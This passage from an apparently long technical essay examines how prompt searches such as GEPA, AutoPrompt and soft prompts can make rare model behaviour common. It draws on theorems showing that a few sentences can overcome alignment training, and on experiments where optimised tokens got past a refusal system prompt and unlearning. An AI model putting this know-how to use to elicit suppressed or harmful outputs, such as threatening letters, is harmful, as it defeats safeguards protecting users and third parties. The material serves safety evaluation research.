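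Guided searches also fail, sometimes badly. *ESPO* (2026) started from a deliberately weak prompt that averaged 31.1%. GEPA raised this to 70.9% and the paper's own method to 74.7%, but MIPROv2 reached only 44.0%. GEPA did worse in *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), where it started from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. A method that tested several explanations of the failures and sometimes restarted at random reached 87.6% from the same prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that, with a tight budget, both GEPA and OPRO returned the starting prompt unchanged on one question-answering task. One unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that no prompt with a large effect exists.

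### Searches that use probabilities and gradients

The methods so far score a prompt by the model's finished outputs, but a finer score is possible with access to the model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues rate a prompt by its loss, −log p(y|x), where y is the desired output. Software feeds in y and reads off the probability of each token, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. The software also blanks out parts of the prompt to see which ones help, and a language model uses that information to rewrite the prompt. Across 23 reasoning tasks, the resulting prompts averaged 80.6%, against 78.0% for the best competing method.

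That is a small gain, but a loss has a much larger advantage when the desired output is rare. Suppose an output has probability 10^−12 under x0 and a change of wording raises this to 10^−10. Someone who draws a thousand samples under each prompt will see no difference, but the loss falls by 4.6 nats. A search that uses probabilities can therefore move steadily towards an output that it has never sampled. The person running it must know the output in advance, so the method is better suited to eliciting a known sentence than to finding a new proof.

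AutoPrompt, from 2020, uses gradients. It puts a row of placeholder tokens in front of the task and scores them by the probability the model gives to the correct answers on a set of labelled examples. A language model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Backpropagation, which computes how each number inside a network affects its result, gives the direction in which a small change to each input vector would raise the score. AutoPrompt uses this to estimate the effect of putting any other token in a given position. It then measures the actual scores of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one backward pass through the network provides rough estimates for a million possible replacements.

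The search produces a string of real tokens that often makes no sense to a reader, because the score doesn't reward grammar. Some later methods add a penalty for improbable text, which makes the prompt more readable but lowers its score.

Soft prompts are input vectors that don't have to correspond to tokens. The developer places, for example, 20 vectors in front of the task, freezes the model's weights and computes the loss on labelled examples. Backpropagation gives a correction for every number in the vectors, software applies a small fraction of it, and the process repeats until the loss stops falling. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, every step adjusts 81,920 numbers. The resulting vectors can't be reliably translated into words. Since no natural context contains such vectors, μ(x*) is zero and the ceiling n/μ(x*) is infinite. Soft prompts are relevant to the anchoring argument partly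 because they measure how far any context could push a model.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) points out that soft prompts need access to a model's gradients or parameters, so they can't be used with many closed models. Developers have that access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open one. Some researchers search for the vectors without gradients. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (Cai, Huang and He, 2026) uses evolution strategies, which make random changes to the vectors and favour the changes that score well.

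### Contexts that build up from past work

Many systems search over contexts without anyone describing it that way. An agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) may write a note after each task about what succeeded. Software stores the notes and puts the relevant ones into the context for the next task. The search's input is the record of past work, and its score is whether a task succeeded, or only the agent's opinion of whether it did. The result is a growing file of notes that a person can read, given enough time.

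Worked examples accumulate in the same way. Suppose the invoice firm keeps the same instruction and sends a thousand reminders, each drafted only once. It then stores the ten that brought in money fastest and shows them to the model as examples of good work. About ten of the thousand are threats, and if threats bring in money fastest, nearly all the stored examples will be threats. The model then writes each new reminder with these threats in its context, even though the instruction has not changed.

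Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always improve even the intended score. *ESPO* found that adding worked examples to its weak instruction lowered the average from 31.1% to 29.7%, because they reinforced the wrong behaviour. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) followed GEPA over two phases of command-line tasks, in which the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The added lines were named lessons about particular tasks, and lessons from the first phase made the agent worse on later tasks.

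The optimiser can have a memory too. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent improves another model's prompt. It keeps notes on what it has learned, goes back to earlier versions when an approach fails, and chooses the final prompt based on the whole history rather than the highest score. Two contexts therefore change at once, the prompt and the notes that influence each revision.

Evolutionary program search puts a model's best outputs back into its context. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, starts with a program and a second program that scores it. Software places a few high-scoring programs from an archive in the model's context, asks for a better one, runs the result, and adds it to the archive if it scores well. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the approach to larger pieces of code. Both systems search for better programs, and the contexts are a by-product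 of selecting earlier ones. People can read the programs and contexts as code, though it may be hard to see why a program works.

Successors from 2026 include AdaEvolve, which *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) cites alongside a paper whose title describes simple baselines as competitive with code evolution. There is little evidence on whether they are. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) report an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking. None had been compared, on an equal budget, with a random search or a search restarted from the original program. They also cite *Evolution or Illusion?* for the finding that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of strategies.

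Agrawal and colleagues tried GEPA on a similar problem, writing code for an AMD chip, and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware the code used. GPT-4o averaged 4.3% with up to ten rounds of corrections and 30.5% with GEPA's search. A single prompt from that search, reused for every program, gave 26.9%, so most of the benefit can be kept by adding the same text to each new task.

### Why counting candidates understates a guided search

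Best-of-n over prompts can drift by at most log n nats. The limit for a guided search comes from comparing it with a blind search, in which the proposer receives random guesses instead of real feedback. If the feedback at each of T steps can take K values, the guesses all match the real feedback with probability 1/K^T, and the blind search then ends exactly as the guided one would. So no final prompt can be more than K^T times as likely in the guided search as in the blind one, which limits drift to T · log K nats. Best-of-n is the case with a single feedback message, the index of the winning prompt, which has n possible values.

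The table applies this to searches that each try 20 candidates. The last row uses surprisal in place of log K, assuming two nats for each token of a diagnosis.

| What reaches the next proposal | Ceiling, in nats |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end, when the best of 20 wins | 3.0 |
| Whether each edit was an improvement | 13.9 |
| The exact score of each candidate on 50 questions | 78.6 |
| A 100-token diagnosis after each candidate | about 4,000 |

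Even if the only feedback is whether each edit is accepted or rejected, the search can gain a factor of up to about a million over the same search without feedback, because the decisions compound like the rounds of selection in an agent's loop. A written diagnosis raises this limit so high that it no longer constrains the search, and a gradient with tens of thousands of numbers raises it further. These are upper limits, and most of the information in an error message is irrelevant to improving the score. They also don't measure how far the proposer's ordinary prompts are from natural contexts, because they compare the search only with its version without feedback.

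Yang and Shi measured the practical effect with the number of trials held equal. On their prompt tasks, a model could propose up to seven revisions. In one arm it always revised the original prompt, and the best attempt was selected. In the other it revised the best prompt so far. Across seven tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, the second arm was 23.8 points more accurate on new examples. It was still 15.7 points ahead when it received four raw failures per round and the first arm received more feedback, in the form of a summary of every failure.

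Their test with Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, shows why building on earlier edits helps. The model had to sort questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback on its errors. Both searches included an added instruction for the reviser to copy such facts into the prompt. The search that built on earlier edits reached 85.6%, while the one that restarted each time reached 31.7% because it kept only the four names it saw in the first round. A proposer that has never seen the names is unlikely to produce all twelve, however many samples it draws.

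Yang and Shi acknowledge that they chose or built most of these tasks so that success depended on hidden rules, which favours a search that accumulates such rules. On a translation task whose options were already in the prompt, the same added sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. A larger proposer brought no clear gain on the three tasks where they tried one. This fits poorly with Chang and Chen's finding about stronger teachers, though the two papers used different models and tasks.

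The quality of the feedback matters as well as its quantity. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) attributes GEPA's efficiency partly to failed runs, which often show what went wrong, such as a wrong tool or a missing step, so a reviser can make a specific edit. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changed how GEPA chooses the examples the reviser reads. With half as many rollouts, its prompts for tracking what a customer wants in a dialogue beat GEPA's by 7.7 points on familiar services and 5.2 points on new ones.

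Capping rollouts is a poor way to limit how hard a system searches. Yang and Shi found that the reviser used only 2% to 15% of GEPA's tokens, while testing candidates used the rest. A developer who tests each candidate on fewer examples can fit many more guided revisions into the same budget.

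## Why can a few sentences of context make a rare behaviour common?

A prompt search can find short texts that greatly change a language model's behaviour. The usual explanation is that the model acts like a mixture of sources. Novelists, lawyers, advertisers and blackmailers all wrote parts of the training text, and the best prediction of the next sentence depends on which of them wrote the last one.

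### Context as evidence about the source

Give each source i a prior weight w_i, which is its share of the model's output when there is no context. Let p_i(x) be the probability that source i would write the text x. By Bayes' rule, the source's weight after the context x is

w_i(x) = w_i · p_i(x) / Σ_j w_j · p_j(x),

and the model's outputs follow the average of the sources under the new weights:

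p(y|x) = Σ_i w_i(x) · p_i(y|x).

A context x that every source is equally likely to produce leaves the weights unchanged, however long it is. The log-odds of one source against all the others change by the logarithm of how many times more likely x is under that source than under the rest. Each sentence therefore adds a term to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds.

Suppose a trained model gives blackmail letters a prior weight of e^−25, about 1 in 72 billion, and each sentence of context adds 10 nats of evidence that the text is a blackmail letter. Ten nats means that the sentence is 22,000 times more likely in a blackmail letter than elsewhere. A 20-token sentence reaches that ratio if each token is about 1.65 times more likely.

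| Sentences of context | Log-odds of the source | Its share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | 1 in 72 billion |
| 1 | −15 | 3 in 10 million |
| 2 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | +5 | 99.3% |
| 4 | +15 | 99.99997% |

The third sentence raises the probability of the source from under 1% to over 99%, although it carries no more evidence than the first or the second. A search that scores only a few sampled replies per prompt would probably detect nothing before the third sentence, while one that reads the model's probabilities would detect the earlier increases. Without any context, you would need about 50 billion samples for an even chance of getting one blackmail letter.

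### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a set of theorems, which they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They assume that every sentence has a true score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, and they judge a model by the expected score of its next sentence. They then split the model into a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

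P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

Three numbers describe the split:

- α is the prior weight of the bad component.
- β is the least evidence, in nats, that a sentence from the bad component provides on average. After any number of sentences sampled from P₋, the expected KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ over the next sentence must exceed β.
- γ is a negative score that the bad component's expected score never exceeds, whatever the prompt.

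Theorem 1 concerns the length of prompt that is enough to bring the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, for any small ε. That length, in sentences, is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β.

The first term accounts for overcoming the prior, the second for shrinking the good component's remaining influence, and log 4 is a constant from the proof. With log 1/α = 25, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.9 sentences. Wolf and colleagues consider values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β possible for Meta's LLaMA models.

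The sufficient length depends on α only through its logarithm, so training that makes a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9 nats, or 0.7 of a sentence. Theorem 4 gives a similar result for selection for safety. If software draws n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the length sufficient for the attacker grows by (log n)/β. A thousand draws therefore multiply the computation for every reply by a thousand but raise the length only from 2.9 sentences to 3.6. In the blackmail example, 0.7% of replies still come from the other sources after three sentences, so a thousand draws will include at least one of those 99.9% of the time. After four sentences, the chance that they include one is 0.03%.

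Protective text in the context works somewhat better, because the amount of text an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the protective text (Theorem 2). In a conversation, the model's refusals are also evidence for the good component, so an attacker needs more text if they spread it over several turns.

The strong assumption in these results is γ, which requires a component that stays bad after every possible prompt. A component that turns harmless when the context looks suspicious doesn't qualify. Splitting the model into two components assumes very little, since any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. The condition on β, which requires the two components to keep differing, also matters less than it seems, because if they stopped differing, the supposedly good one would be writing the same bad text. The theorem also needs α to be above zero, and no amount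 of sampling can distinguish a very small α from zero.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. They chose agreeableness as the behaviour and took positive and negative statements from an existing dataset. Nobody knows how to extract a real component from a network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the negative statements as a stand-in for P₋ and used the unmodified chat model as a stand-in for P₊. Comparing the two gave a β of about 20.

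They then sampled prompts from the fine-tuned copy, fed them to the chat model and measured the KL divergence of the copy from the chat model as the prompts grew longer. In theory, the divergence starts at no more than log 1/α, and this ceiling falls by β with each sentence. A line fitted to the divergence over the first three sentences gave a ratio of log 1/α to β of about 3, which predicts that the chat model will start to behave like the copy after about three sentences. In the measurements, it did so after a similar number, and a protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

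The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it. The line is based on three sentences, the formula behind it is only an upper bound, and the copy isn't a component of the chat model. A model that only imitated the tone of the preceding text might produce a similar curve. The more useful finding is that prompts sampled from a fine-tuned copy were enough to change the original model's behaviour. Another of the paper's theorems predicts this. Under the paper's estimates of β and of the variation between prompts, a little over five sentences sampled at random from P₋ should work at least nine times in ten. An attacker who has a good stand-in for the source may therefore not need to search.

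The same experiment on the base model, before any training on human feedback, gave a β about five times smaller. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. If training, for example, lowered the prior from e^−5 to e^−25 while raising β from 2 to 10, the break-even point would stay at 2.5 sentences.

### Do language models really update like this?

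*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its setup, a network learns to predict sequences from many tasks without being told which task each sequence comes from. The best possible predictor is the Bayesian mixture over those tasks, and the network's extra prediction error equals the KL divergence of that mixture from the network. Training that reduces this error therefore brings the network closer to predicting by Bayes' rule. However, real models have limited capacity and data, and developers also train them on rewards, which this argument doesn't cover.

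The most direct test on an ordinary chat model comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character, using five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted, among them a psychopath and a narcissist. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state to push it towards or away from the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of an in-character answer is

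b + c · N^(1−d) + a · m,

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. As the mixture picture predicts, the share of in-character answers barely moved at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. The formula's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

In the simple theory, d = 0 and every example counts equally, but the fits needed d above zero, so later examples added less than earlier ones. Suppose the first sentence of the blackmail context adds 10 nats and d is one half. With a prior of e^−25, reaching even odds then takes just over six sentences instead of two and a half, and with a prior of e^−50 it takes 25 instead of five. Very rare behaviours are therefore harder to reach than Theorem 1 suggests, but the number of sentences needed is still tiny compared with the number of draws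 needed in sampling, which the same change in the prior multiplies by 72 billion.

The correlation of 0.98 deserves some caution. The held-out data came from steering strengths left out of the fit, so it is weak evidence that the formula would predict a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues also chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, and they fitted the formula to averages over many questions. Steering did behave like a change of prior, moving the whole curve left or right. With long contexts, the model stayed in character almost regardless of the steering, even when steered away from the persona.

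Other tests contradict the strict version of the theory. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a learner with this property generates more data itself, its predictions stay the same on average, because it has received no new information. The models they tested violated this property, so the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise reports that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

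A few sentences of context can make a rare behaviour common even if the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, as long as the log-odds of a source keep rising as the context supplies more text typical of it. The persona experiments show that they do. The violations of Bayes' rule matter more for claims about what a context can't do, because those claims assume that the model only reweights sources.

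Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters generated by random processes with hidden states. Most of the processes were designed for the study, so they were unlikely to appear in any training data. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state. A linear readout recovered these probabilities from the models' activations, with R² (the share of variation explained) peaking between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing these probabilities in the activations with unrelated values made the models' predictions much worse. But the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle, and the study used only processes that the models could learn to predict well. So a model can apparently learn an unfamiliar source from context, but it needs far more text than the few sentences that can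 call up a familiar one.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found two separate mechanisms for inferring a task from context in small networks trained from scratch. In one task, the networks predicted the rolls of loaded dice. When the rolls came from a die in the training set, the network's internal state was close to an average of one vector per known die, weighted by each die's Bayesian probability given the rolls. When the rolls came from a new die, networks trained on enough different dice could predict from the frequencies in the context, using internal directions almost at right angles to the first set. This second mechanism does more than reweight the known dice, though it could still count as Bayesian if the prior covered dice that were not in the training set.

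### What no prompt can produce

An example with two coins shows the limits of pure reweighting. An ideal predictor is trained on sequences from two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Its prediction is always a weighted average of the two, so no prompt can make it predict heads with a probability above 70%. A prompt could give the 70% coin 80% of the weight, which would make the next prediction exactly 60%. But the predictor would not go on imitating a 60% coin, because each new flip would shift the weights again.

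Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied this predictor and many others in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* by trying every possible prompt up to a maximum length. The best prompt for making this predictor imitate the 70% coin is a run of heads, rather than a sequence with 70% heads. Each head adds 1.25 nats of evidence for the 70% coin, and each tail subtracts 0.98. Ten flips with seven heads therefore give 5.8 nats, while ten heads give 12.5, even though the 70% coin would produce ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time.

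The same reasoning applies to Theorem 1, where β is the average evidence in text sampled from the bad source. A search can pick sentences that provide much stronger evidence than average, so it may need fewer sentences than the theorem's upper bound.

Demonstrations can fall short for the same reason. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players of varying skill choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They searched for the eight-move prompt that led to the highest winnings. Records of expert play did worse than the best prompts, which stuck to the machine that paid more and hardly tried the other. An expert record had to be four times as long to produce the same winnings.

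Genewein and colleagues identify two kinds of target that prompts may be unable to reach. One is a task that differs substantially from everything in the training mixture. Such a task has a prior weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. They admit it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model.

A prompt cannot always make a predictor expect a mixture of tasks, even if the predictor knows each of them. Researchers trained small networks on coins of every possible bias, then looked for a prefix, a short text placed before the sequence, that would make a network consider two coins equally likely, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A prefix with mostly heads favours high biases, one with mostly tails favours low ones, and a balanced one favours biases near 50%. The resulting distribution over biases always has a single peak, so no sequence of flips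 can produce the two peaks that the target needs.

This limit depends on the training mixture. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor that can reach any mixture in a given class because it treats the prompt as a program describing the desired mixture. They call this construction artificial, but models trained to follow instructions may be closer to it than coin predictors are, since a user can ask for one style half the time and another style the other half.

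Soft prompts, made of optimised input vectors instead of tokens, can produce behaviour that real tokens cannot. In the coin experiments the target was a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, and the prefix had six positions. An ideal predictor that has seen h heads in six flips puts the chance of the next head at (h + 1)/8, which is 12.5% for no heads and 25% for one. Neither equals 20%, and after so few flips the estimate keeps changing as new ones arrive. An exhaustive search over all 64 prefixes of real flips therefore failed to match the ideal predictor for that coin, which always predicts 20%. Six soft vectors succeeded, for both types of network tested, by putting the network into an internal state that no six flips could produce.

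Even soft prompts failed to reach the two-coin mixture. Lengthening them from six vectors to 25 didn't help, but changing the network's weights did. Yet soft prompts worked surprisingly well on an untrained transformer (the type of network behind most language models). With the right six vectors, it came close to the ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to find the vectors. The mixture picture can't explain this, because an untrained network has no sources to reweight.

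### Is every output still typical of some source?

If context only reweights sources, then the model's probability for an output is an average of the sources' probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

p(y|x) ≤ max_i p_i(y|x).

So part of the anchoring argument still holds. A search over contexts can make one source dominate, but it can't make an output common if every source would almost never produce it. If every source gives an output a probability of at most 10^−12 in a given context, then so does the model, and choosing the best of a thousand draws raises that to at most 10^−9.

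A source also works like the families of contexts described earlier, with its prior weight α as the family's share of natural use. If natural contexts come from the same mixture as the model's outputs, sampling both context and reply from one source makes any text at most 1/α times as likely as it is under the whole mixture. For the blackmail letters, this limits the increase in log-probability to at most 25 nats, however long the context is. A search that selects the most effective contexts can exceed this limit.

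The inequality doesn't establish that typical behaviour is safe. The original argument only required people to trust the average over sources. A source with a weight of 1 in 72 billion contributes almost nothing to that average, and a test of a billion replies without context would most likely contain no example of it. Yet three sentences of context can make that source account for nearly all of the model's output. If a search can choose the context, people must be able to trust every source that some context can single out and the score might favour. Training text contains many sources that nobody would trust to write a firm's letters, such as blackmailers, whose typical replies would be harmful.

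"Typical" is also a weaker restriction than it seems, because the limit is on p_i(y|x), which depends on the context. If the context includes a particular customer's debts and family circumstances, a source that writes threatening letters may produce a letter unlike any in the training data. That letter is typical only of what such a writer would do with that information.

How much the inequality rules out also depends on how finely the model is divided into sources. If each source is a broad genre, it rules out a great deal, but nobody has shown that real models consist of a fixed set of genres. Solomonoff's universal predictor is the opposite extreme, an idealised mixture of every distribution that a computer program could generate. Genewein and colleagues show that some prompt brings it arbitrarily close to any of these distributions, although the prompt may have to be very long, and whether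 short prompts would suffice is an open problem. For this predictor, every computable behaviour is typical of some source. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a mixture over programs may be a better way to think about frontier models. If so, the inequality gives less protection as models become more capable.

Finally, real networks do more than reweight the sources in their training data. The small networks of Yan and colleagues predicted dice from outside their training set, and soft prompts drew useful predictions from an untrained network. The inequality therefore can't serve as a guarantee. However, neither result shows that a few ordinary sentences can take a large model beyond all its sources, and how far short prompts move such models has to be measured.

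The inequality also limits desirable outputs, as the factor n does in best-of-n. Reweighting the sources can't by itself make a proof common if every source is very unlikely to write it all at once. Building the proof over many steps can still work, because each finished step changes what every source is likely to write next.

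## How far have searches moved real models?

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Researchers began applying it to language models in earnest around 2023 (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, *When control meets large language models*, 2026). In control theory, a system's reachable set contains every output that some input of a given length makes it produce. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues were the first to systematically measure reachable sets for language models, though only for outputs one token long.

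### Which next tokens can a short prompt produce?

Bhargava and colleagues took short passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a prompt to put in front of each passage. For a passage s and a limit of k prompt tokens, the reachable set is

R_k(s) = { y : some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + s with y }.

The model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has exactly one result. For each passage, the researchers chose a target token and looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the most likely next token. They built prompts of one to three tokens by trying the whole vocabulary at each position, and found longer ones with a gradient-guided search that builds on AutoPrompt. The table shows how often they succeeded.

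| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly by rank | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the least surprising, because a language model often ranks the true next token first without any help. The last row is more relevant to the anchoring argument. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so half of the uniformly drawn targets ranked below 32,000th, where sampling would almost never produce them. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer still moved almost half of all the targets to first place, and prompts of four tokens were enough for some of the model's least likely targets.

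If a prompt works by supplying evidence, as in the mixture picture, a less likely target should need a longer prompt. The data fit this only loosely. Targets that were already fairly likely never needed long prompts, but otherwise neither a target's initial probability nor its rank predicted prompt length well. One possible reason is that the search may put the target token itself in the prompt, and models readily copy tokens from their prompts. The comparison also leaves out the 54% of targets that the search failed to reach, which may need prompts of more than ten tokens.

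The 46.4% is a lower bound, because the gradient search ran for only 34 rounds at each prompt length, about two minutes on one processor for the smaller models. For the true next tokens, the share that the search failed to reach fell roughly exponentially as the permitted prompt length grew, but nobody knows whether that continues past ten tokens.

Reaching first place also doesn't make a token probable. A token can rank first with a probability of 5% if every other token has a lower one. If it started at one in ten billion, the prompt has raised its log-probability by 20 nats, yet sampling from the model would still produce it only one time in twenty.

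### What the self-attention theorem excludes

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable for a self-attention layer, the component of a transformer that passes information between tokens. At each position, the layer gives every token a weight based on how well its vector matches the vector at that position, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' transformed vectors. The weights add up to one, so more weight on the prompt's tokens leaves less for the passage's tokens.

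Take position i in the passage, and let a_i be the layer's output there when there is no prompt. Split a_i into a part that points along the desired output and a part perpendicular to it, b_i. To produce the desired output exactly, the prompt has to cancel b_i. The theorem shows that k prompt tokens can't do this if

‖b_i‖ > k · (e^α / g_i) · σ_v · M_u.

Here M_u is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector and σ_v is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch it, so their product is the largest contribution one prompt token could make if it had all the weight. The most weight a single prompt token can have is e^α, and the total weight of the passage's own tokens is g_i, both before the layer scales the weights to add up to one.

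This excludes very little. If the passage's vectors have the same maximum length as the prompt's, then a_i is an average of vectors no longer than σ_v · M_u, and g_i is at most e^α times the number of tokens in the passage. The inequality can therefore hold only if the prompt has fewer tokens than the passage. In practice it excludes even less, because α combines several worst cases and e^α is usually far larger than any weight a real token receives.

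The theorem also covers only a single layer, while a language model stacks dozens of them with other operations in between. Bhargava and colleagues describe the case of a complete model as an open problem. The theorem's target is also an exact set of vectors, but many different vectors lead to the same next token. So the theorem doesn't establish that any particular token is out of reach for a complete model.

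### How many longer outputs can short prompts reach?

For longer outputs there is a limit that holds for every model and every search, however clever. If the model always picks its likeliest token, each prompt leads to one output, so the number of reachable outputs can't exceed the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^k prompts of k tokens and V^m possible strings of m tokens. The share of strings that those prompts can reach is therefore at most

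V^k / V^m = V^(k−m).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and one output per prompt, prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at most about one in 10^47 of all 20-token strings. Sampling loosens this limit slightly, because up to a thousand different outputs can each have a probability of at least 1/1,000 under the same prompt. Even then, at most about one in 10^44 strings reaches that probability under any of these prompts. The limit did not affect the single-token experiments, where there are far more prompts than targets.

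The limit of one in 10^47 excludes mostly gibberish, because nearly all 20-token strings are gibberish that nobody would want or fear. If ordinary text has a surprisal of two nats per token, there are roughly e^40, or 2 × 10^17, typical 20-token passages. There are about 10^47 ten-token prompts, so counting alone doesn't rule out any of those passages. Each prompt token can take 50,000 values, or 10.8 nats, so the limit starts to exclude sensible text only when the output is more than about five times as long as the prompt.

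It also limits which exact strings a search can reach, not which kinds of behaviour. There are roughly 10^260 typical texts of 300 tokens, and ten-token prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of them. But any threatening letter to the invoice firm's customers would do damage, and a search needs to reach only one.

### Exact texts and the prompts that elicit them

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, measured how short a prompt can be and still make a model produce a particular text word for word. They define the adversarial compression ratio as the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that elicits it. If a text from the training data has a ratio above one, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text, they take this as a sign that the model has memorised it.

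Their procedure starts from five random tokens and optimises them with the same kind of gradient-guided search. If the prompt works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if not, with five more. They ran it on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, for four kinds of text:

- 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, for which the search never found a prompt shorter than the string.
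- Sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, which also never yielded a shorter prompt.
- Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data, some of which did, mainly ones that appear many times on the internet.
- Famous quotations, almost half of which did on the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations. The search could also elicit strings that were not in the training data, but only with prompts at least as long as the strings themselves. In those cases most of the information presumably comes from the prompt, much as it does when a user types a sentence and asks the model to repeat it.

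This gives some support to the anchoring argument. By the count above, there are more four-token prompts than typical 20-token news sentences, so the limit would allow far shorter prompts than the search found. Short prompts seem to retrieve exact texts that a model already stores, but not texts chosen in advance from outside its training data. The search may have missed shorter prompts, but a second method without gradients gave the same general pattern, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one optimiser.

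The pattern holds only for targets fixed beforehand. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that "count from 1 to 1000" produces thousands of tokens from a very short prompt, even though the model hasn't memorised anything in the usual sense. Similarly, a one-line request for a threatening letter can produce a new letter hundreds of tokens long. A search for high scores can end with any output that scores well, so the prompt doesn't have to specify each word.

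The experiments on suppressed text are less comforting. When the researchers told Llama-2-7B-chat to give a famous quote and added two optimised tokens, it produced one particular 16-word quotation. When they added a system prompt telling it not to give famous quotes, it refused. They then optimised new tokens with the system prompt in place, and the model produced the same quotation again with nearly the same number of tokens.

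Training the model to forget did not work much better. Schwarzschild and colleagues taught a small model, Phi-1.5, facts about invented authors and then trained it to unlearn some of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, it no longer gave any of those answers word for word when asked, but prompts shorter than the answer could still elicit a considerable share of them. They also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Optimised prompts that contained no information about the answers elicited 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the one trained to forget. The fact that a model rarely shows a behaviour under ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about what a searched prompt will elicit, especially if a developer has trained that behaviour away.

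### Whole outputs from newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole stories, but asked for a measurable quality rather than an exact text. After an unrelated opening, they asked the model for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, scored the result with a classifier, and told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. They repeated this for up to five turns. They counted a model as fully controllable if it could come within 0.1 of every formality value from at least 90% of openings.

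With a bare request, none of the three models tested was fully controllable. Adding five worked examples to the first request made Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B fully controllable, but not SmolLM3-3B. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the range. Even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories picked at random. The models often overshot after feedback instead of settling on the target.

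Cheng and colleagues checked that other inputs do produce the formality values they asked for, so this result doesn't show that current models are hard to move. It shows that a plain numerical request is a clumsy way to steer a small model, and leaves open what an optimiser could find.

Their statistical guarantee has the same limitation. They divide the range of outcomes into N bins and run at least

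log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

conversations, and never fewer than N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then includes every bin that a random conversation reaches with probability p or more. For ten bins, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 528 conversations. The formula makes no assumptions about the model, so it works for any system. However, it is a form of sampling from natural contexts, and it treats every outcome rarer than p as out of reach. Lowering p to one in a billion would take more than five billion conversations. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for showing what ordinary users can get.

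No published study seems to have combined optimised prompts, long outputs and a leading model of 2026. Such a study would give much more direct evidence on the question.

### Counting soft prompts

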